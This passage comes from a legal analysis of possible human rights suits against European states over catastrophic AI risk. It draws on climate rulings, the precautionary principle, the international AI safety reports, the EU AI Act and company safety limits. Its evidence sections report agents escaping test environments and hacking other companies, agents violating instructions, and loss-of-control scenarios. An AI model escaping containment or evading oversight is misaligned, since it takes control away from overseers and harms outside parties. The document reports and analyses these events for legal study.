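The judges unanimously found no violation of Article 8, but they described a duty that could help in other cases. According to the Court's summary, *Judgment concerning Norway* (2025), a state making decisions about the environment and climate must carry out an adequate, timely and comprehensive impact assessment, in good faith and based on the best available science. Loyens & Loeff's *The core of the Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway ruling* adds that the state must do this before it authorises a potentially dangerous activity.

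The assessment before the 2016 licences had been incomplete, but Norway still won because exploration does not automatically lead to production. The government still had to approve any extraction and could assess the emissions then. The Court also rejected complaints about discrimination, climate anxiety and indigenous rights (Heri and Jamali 2025, *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg*).

This duty suits an AI claim better than the demand for a carbon budget, because a state can assess a danger without agreeing on how much of it is acceptable. It also covers harm that other people cause later, such as the harm from burning the oil. By analogy, a state might have to consider how criminals could misuse a model before approving it.

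The difficulty, as in France, is that states do not license frontier models. An association could challenge another official approval, such as a data centre permit, but the planning authority would object that it assesses noise and electricity use, not what a company might train there. If the state introduced a licence, it could argue, as Norway did, that it may wait until a later stage and test the model before release. The claimants would reply, as they might in Germany, that testing at that stage is too late to prevent an accident during development.

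### The test claim in Bern and Strasbourg

In Switzerland, the claimants would begin with a letter to the Federal Council and the responsible departments. If they asked only for binding controls on frontier AI, they would repeat the part of the women's request that even the Strasbourg Court placed outside Article 6, so they should also make demands that officials can meet under existing law. For example, if a statute already required power companies to protect the grid against cyberattacks, the association could ask the supervisor to check for attacks that use AI.

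The residents should sign the letter too, although they would probably fail both in the Swiss courts and in Strasbourg. Their participation would show that individuals could not get a hearing, which was one reason the Strasbourg Court gave for admitting KlimaSeniorinnen. The association should ask each Swiss court for a separate decision on its own standing. If the Swiss courts again ignored the question, or relied on a forecast about AI without examining the evidence, the association could complain under Article 6. It would still have to persuade the Strasbourg Court that the dispute was directly decisive for its members' rights. The Court interpreted this requirement generously for associations, but it did so because of the special features of climate change.

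A victory in Strasbourg would give the claimants a finding much like the declaration in the test claim, but an order with a deadline would be less certain. The Court let Switzerland choose how to comply, with the Committee of Ministers, a body of representatives of the member states' governments, supervising. The committee has asked for another report in 2026 because implementation remains insufficient, according to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*. In October 2026 the campaigners complained that Switzerland was still refusing to carry out the judgment and did not want an independent national climate council to monitor its policy (Greenpeace Schweiz's *Klima-Urteil*, 2026).

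The Court went further in the Italian waste case, giving Italy two years from the date the judgment became final to adopt coordinated measures against the pollution, including a comprehensive strategy and independent monitoring. The Court reserves such orders for widespread and persistent failures that affect many people. In the Italian case, it had decades of official findings about the waste near Naples, and AI claimants would need a similarly long record of inaction to expect a deadline.

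## AI petitions already filed and the evidence a claimant could bring

It is uncertain whether anyone has sued a state on human rights grounds over catastrophic AI risk. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden wrote in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the international human rights system had yet to grapple with AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Two filings from 2026 come fairly close to the test claim, but one concerned governments' own use of AI and the other is against companies. Claimants may therefore have no precedent on AI. They would have to supply what judges relied on in the climate cases: science that both sides accepted, proof that the state knew of the danger, and a measurable standard.

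### The filings of 2026

On 13 August 2026, India's Supreme Court declined to hear a petition for judicial guidelines on how the national and state governments use AI, and asked the national government to consider the request instead (Shrivastava, 2026, *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use*). The petitioner wanted judges to fill a gap in regulation, as the test claim does. But the petition seems to have been about issues such as facial recognition, surveillance and bias, so a ruling would have been little guide to how judges treat a feared catastrophe. In France and Switzerland, claimants can challenge the government's answer to such a request in court, so the outcome would have been less final there.

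On 12 November, four American nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026). Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' statements that the technology could one day destroy humanity.

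The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, which govern how companies treat consumers and competitors. The judge will not have to decide whether a state owes anyone protection from AI or whether a court may tell a legislature to act, so even a complete victory would not test any way of suing a state.

Four days later, California sued OpenAI over 80 incidents in which the company had allegedly lost control of its AI systems (Linford, 2026, *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*). The state is the plaintiff in that case, but both lawsuits might still produce evidence for claims elsewhere, because American courts can make companies hand over internal documents. Some of these documents could show what developers told government officials about the dangers, and when.

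### The argument that states must already regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, who teach law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They start from the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which calls for cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. They contend that this principle has spread beyond environmental law and become a general principle of international law.

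They then apply it to the right to life. In their view, the positive obligation to protect life includes taking precautions against any grave, large-scale threat, even if nobody can say how likely it is. They accept that scientists disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe, but hold that most consider it greater than zero. They argue that states must therefore assess the danger and set up a legal framework for licensing and supervising AI development, including by private companies.

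This conclusion would suit the test claim very well, because the claimants would not need to prove that a catastrophe is likely and the state would have to adopt the sort of binding controls they want. But a judge would have to accept both parts of the argument, and there are good reasons to doubt each.

#### Uncertain threats to life

Druzin and colleagues recognise that the "real and immediate risk" test would make human rights law of little use against uncertain dangers. They reply that a potential threat is enough when the activity is dangerous, such as running a rubbish tip or a reservoir near homes. The Dutch Supreme Court reasoned in much the same way in Urgenda.

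The Strasbourg judgments cited in support of AI claims are weaker support than suggested, because they concerned disasters that had already happened. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, gas at a rubbish tip had exploded and killed 39 people. In *Kolyadenko and Others v. Russia* (2012), water from a reservoir had flooded the applicants' homes. Nobody could deny that the danger had been real, whereas AI claimants would have to prove this before any disaster occurred.

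The professors also draw on the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In a general comment on the right to life, the Committee wrote that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats", and that a state can violate the right even if no one dies. Its wording is broader than the Strasbourg Court's. But general comments do not bind national judges, and the Committee mentioned the precautionary approach only when discussing the environment.

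One of the Committee's decisions that they cite, *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), may help a government. Torres Strait Islanders complained that rising seas would make their homes uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. The Committee considered that future threat but found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect or relocate them. The islanders won on their rights to home and family life and to their culture. A government facing the test claim could likewise argue that it still has time to act.

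The article's best argument is that judges interpret human rights to give practical, effective protection, and a right to life that applied only to proven dangers would often protect people too late. This is especially true of extinction, since no court could hear a claim afterwards. Claimants would still have to explain how the catastrophe might happen. Germany's Constitutional Court required such an explanation in the CERN case, however great the feared harm, and would not have accepted a general belief that the risk is above zero.

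#### Precaution as a general rule

Druzin and colleagues cite much of the legal authority against their own argument. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel on genetically modified products noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary international law. In a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a "trend" towards making it customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who thinks the principle obliges states to act against environmental threats, wrote in 2007 that in general international law it applies only to the environment.

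Some supporters of the precautionary principle would make the developer of a risky product prove that it is safe. The International Court of Justice refused to shift the burden of proof in this way in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, so AI claimants should expect to carry the burden.

EU law offers more support. The EU's General Court has treated precaution as a general principle that covers public health and consumer safety as well as the environment. In *Pillbox 38* (2016), the Court of Justice said that the EU legislature had to act once it knew of serious scientific information about a new product's potential risks. But the claimant was an electronic cigarette seller challenging existing EU rules. Governments and EU institutions have mostly used precaution to defend restrictions, and the principle may permit restrictions without requiring them. In the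 French pesticide ruling, the judges did use precaution against a state, but they were applying an EU regulation that set out how to assess the products.

Even if precaution were a general rule of international law, its value to claimants would depend on the country. Article 25 of Germany's Basic Law places such rules above statutes, but Dutch judges can set a statute aside only if it conflicts with a written treaty provision or a decision of an international organisation. Claimants would do better to use precaution as the Dutch Supreme Court did in Urgenda, as a guide to interpreting the ECHR, because a judge can accept that without deciding whether the principle is a rule of law in its own right.

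A government would also object that precaution has drawbacks. The article discusses the American law professor John McGinnis, who argues that the benefits of AI are certain and substantial, while experts do not even agree that an existential risk exists. The three professors respond by citing Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, who accepts a large margin of safety for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. That is a fair reply to a government that has done nothing, but it is less useful against one that has some controls, because Sunstein's margin does not indicate how strict they must be. The state could also invoke the right to life, since AI may speed up the search for new medicines and a delay could lead to deaths.

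The article's argument that a state is responsible for threats to people abroad is weaker in Europe. It relies mainly on a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights on environmental damage, and the European Court of Human Rights refused to follow a similar approach in the Portuguese climate case.

### Is there an IPCC for AI?

The closest counterpart to the IPCC's reports is the International AI Safety Report, a series that governments commissioned at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition, published in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the best-known AI researchers, chaired it.

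Twenty-nine countries nominated members of the report's advisory panel, including the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, France, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, though not Belgium, Sweden or the United States. Part of the secretariat sits in Britain's AI Security Institute, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote in a foreword that the report is an essential tool for policymakers. Ministers in the nominating countries could hardly claim never to have heard of the risks it describes.

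But a state's participation in the AI report does not show that it agreed with the findings. The advisory panel gave only technical feedback, and the report carries a disclaimer that its text does not necessarily reflect the views of any government that supported it. A state that disputes the report in court can therefore reply that its nominee only commented on a draft. That reply is not available for the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, because governments approve them line by line, and a state that disputes one is contradicting its own delegates.

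#### What the experts found

The claimants would have fairly concrete evidence on biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The claimants could cite these decisions by the developers themselves. But Bengio and colleagues also note that it is hard to assess how much the need for materials and equipment still limits attackers, and the state would emphasize that uncertainty.

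The findings on loss of control are harder for a claimant to use. The term covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Some experts think such scenarios could plausibly lead even to human extinction. Others consider such disasters implausible, because AI will never develop the necessary abilities or because monitoring will detect dangerous behaviour in time. The report concludes that AI systems lacked the necessary abilities when it was written but were improving in relevant areas.

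Experts disagree about whether loss of control can happen at all, whereas climate scientists disagree mainly about how fast and how severe climate change will be. The disagreement over loss of control need not defeat a claim in Germany, where a danger that experts seriously discuss or cannot exclude may be enough. It would be a much greater problem under the Strasbourg Court's stricter test for access to a court, which requires future harm to be highly probable.

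The report's account of what AI can do is already out of date because its evidence ends before December 2025. At that time, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming jobs that take a person half an hour. In the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure test environments and hacked into other companies, according to *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). These incidents were far from catastrophic, but a government could no longer say that AI systems evade control only in simulations.

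#### The UN panel and other reviews

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established in 2025, is a newer source with a broader mandate. It published its first assessment in July 2026. In it, the panel's 40 members, two of whom are American, warn that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage the risks may lead to catastrophic outcomes. They also write that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that evidence of agents violating instructions is accumulating.

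Claimants should probably cite this assessment first, because it is more recent and expresses a "broad consensus" of its members. Like the Bletchley series, it is legally weak because the members serve in a personal capacity and no government has endorsed the text. Bengio also co-chairs the panel, so a government could object that the two reports are not fully independent. The next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. Claimants who sue before then should reserve the right to add it.

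Research from 2026 could help either side. A claimant could cite *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which refers to early signs that highly autonomous AI systems pursuing goals of their own are "an imminent concern". A state would prefer *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). This review of existing tests found only weak support for loss of control by current and near-term models, though its conclusion is that this reflects immature testing methods and does not mean the risk is low. A judge who read both would probably conclude that the danger is a serious but unsettled scientific question. That may be enough to show that a state must investigate, but it falls short of the scientific agreement the Dutch courts relied on in Urgenda.

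### What governments know and have admitted

State knowledge is the easiest of the three elements to prove. Besides signing the Bletchley Declaration, several governments have made their own statements about the danger. In September 2023, the British deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A court could treat his statement as proof that the British government had considered the worst case, but less easily as an admission that British law was inadequate.

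Officials' actions can be better evidence than their statements. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to trusted partners, to allow time to assess its abilities. Earlier, the government had asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of what they could do in cyberattacks. European claimants cannot sue the United States over this, but they could ask what their own government did about the same models, either by writing to the relevant ministry or by making a freedom of information request well before going to court. A reply that nobody had examined the models would support a claim that the state failed to assess a known danger.

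The American example also shows that a government can delay a release, which is relevant to whether it is reasonable to expect a state to act. A smaller state would answer that American companies have less reason to comply with its requests.

Ministers might admit the danger and still defend waiting. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. A government could cite the risk of acting too early to justify further study, and claimants would cite the risk of waiting. The UN panel describes the same difficulty but puts more weight on the danger that clear evidence will arrive too late. Neither report sets a limit on how long a state may wait, so claimants would have to find one elsewhere.

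### Which standards could a judge apply?

#### The Council of Europe's convention and handbook

The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the ECHR, adopted a convention on AI and human rights in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it, and it then binds only the signatories that have ratified it. Claimants who want to rely on it therefore need to check whether it is in force for the state they want to sue.

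Ratifying the convention would not solve the problem of precision. The convention requires states to assess and reduce risks, and to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights. Its drafters deliberately kept the principles general so that states could apply them flexibly. These provisions would therefore probably fail the Dutch test for direct effect. The convention also excludes national defence and leaves states some choice in how they deal with private companies.

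Claimants might still enforce the state's duty to assess the risk. Like the duty in the Norwegian oil case, it does not depend on agreement about how much risk is acceptable. An association could ask the government for its assessment of frontier AI, then challenge a refusal or an obviously incomplete answer. This would work best in a country where courts can review a failure to follow a required procedure.

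The Council of Europe handbook on AI and human rights explains existing law and is not binding. It refers to a 2016 Committee of Ministers recommendation, also non-binding, that states should prevent abuses by businesses if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real risk". The recommendation does not require the risk to be immediate, which would help AI claimants.

The handbook is more useful as a guide to Strasbourg judgments that judges must take seriously. One of these, *Dubetska and Others v. Ukraine* (2011), concerned families living beside a coal mine and a coal-processing plant. Under that judgment, a state must justify itself with detailed and rigorous data when individuals bear a heavy burden for the rest of the community. Claimants could use this to demand the evidence behind a government's AI policy, though the residents in the test claim face the same danger as everyone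 else rather than bearing it for the community.

#### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is binding and much more specific. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computer operations, a tenth of the threshold in South Korea's AI Basic Act. Models with these capabilities count as posing systemic risk. Since August 2025, their developers have had to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and hacking.

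Druzin and colleagues object that the Act does not directly confront human extinction. Its duties do not, although its preamble names loss of control, self-replicating models and help with biological weapons among the risks developers should consider. The bigger problem for the claimants is that these duties apply to companies, so a member state does not breach them when a company fails to test a model. The Act also sets no maximum level of risk, so a judge could more easily tell whether a developer had carried out an assessment than whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

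The EU AI Act might help claimants more against a state outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom or Switzerland. Since 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members belong to the EU, claimants could use the "common ground" method to argue that most European states now consider binding duties for frontier developers necessary, and that a country without them falls below a shared minimum. This argument is probably the closest AI law comes to the reasoning in Urgenda about the 25 to 40 per cent range for emissions cuts.

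The British government would answer that the 27 states acted together through EU institutions, mainly to create a single market, and did not each conclude that the right to life required such rules. It could add that people in Britain already benefit when a developer makes a model safer for its European customers. The first argument is not very persuasive, because the Act also aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The second would be a question of fact, and to rebut it the claimants would need examples of models or safeguards that differ between Britain and the EU.

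Claimants in the EU could use the AI Act as a benchmark for areas it does not cover. If a government operates a powerful military model without independent testing or incident reports, claimants could ask why it accepts less protection than the law requires of a private company. The government would probably cite secrecy, but secrecy alone does not explain why it could not run such tests internally.

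#### Limits that companies set for themselves

AI developers have set the most precise limits. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and the UN panel notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their internal risk thresholds. Claimants could ask a court to find that a state should at least hold companies to the limits the companies themselves describe as necessary. Judges might be wary of a standard that the regulated company can rewrite, but a law could bar companies from loosening their limits without a regulator's approval.

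Some proposals are precise enough for a judge to apply if a legislature adopted them. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, reports that at the end of November 2026 Anthropic asked the US Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help improve later ones. A court could easily check whether 60 days had passed, but it would have much more trouble explaining why the right to life requires 60 days rather than 30 or 600, unless governments had first agreed on the figure.
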